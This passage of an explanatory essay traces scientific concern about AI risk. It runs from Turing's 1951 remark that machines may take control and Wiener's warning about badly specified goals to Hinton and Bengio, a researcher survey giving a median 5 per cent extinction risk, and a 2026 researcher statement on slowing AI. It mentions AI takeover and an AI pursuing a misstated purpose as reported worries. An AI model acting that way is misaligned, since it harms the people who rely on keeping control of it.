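Scientists had also worried about the danger long before the community existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had stated badly. Anyone who rejects the argument because they think it began with a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction is therefore also wrong about its history.

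More scientists came to share the concern as AI improved. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about it, and Yoshua Bengio turned his research towards safety around the same time. Both had made their names outside LessWrong and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers later that year, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has close ties to the rationalist community, but it contacted people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. About 15 per cent replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so.

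By September 2026 more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement asking governments to work together on a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. To Vima reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. Not all of these signatures are independent of the community, because its ideas had circulated inside the AI companies for years. Hinton's change of mind is better evidence of independent concern. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away until he saw what the new language models could do. He also came to think that digital systems had an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. The rationalists' reputation may have delayed other scientists' concern, but Hinton said he had not worried sooner because he expected much slower progress.
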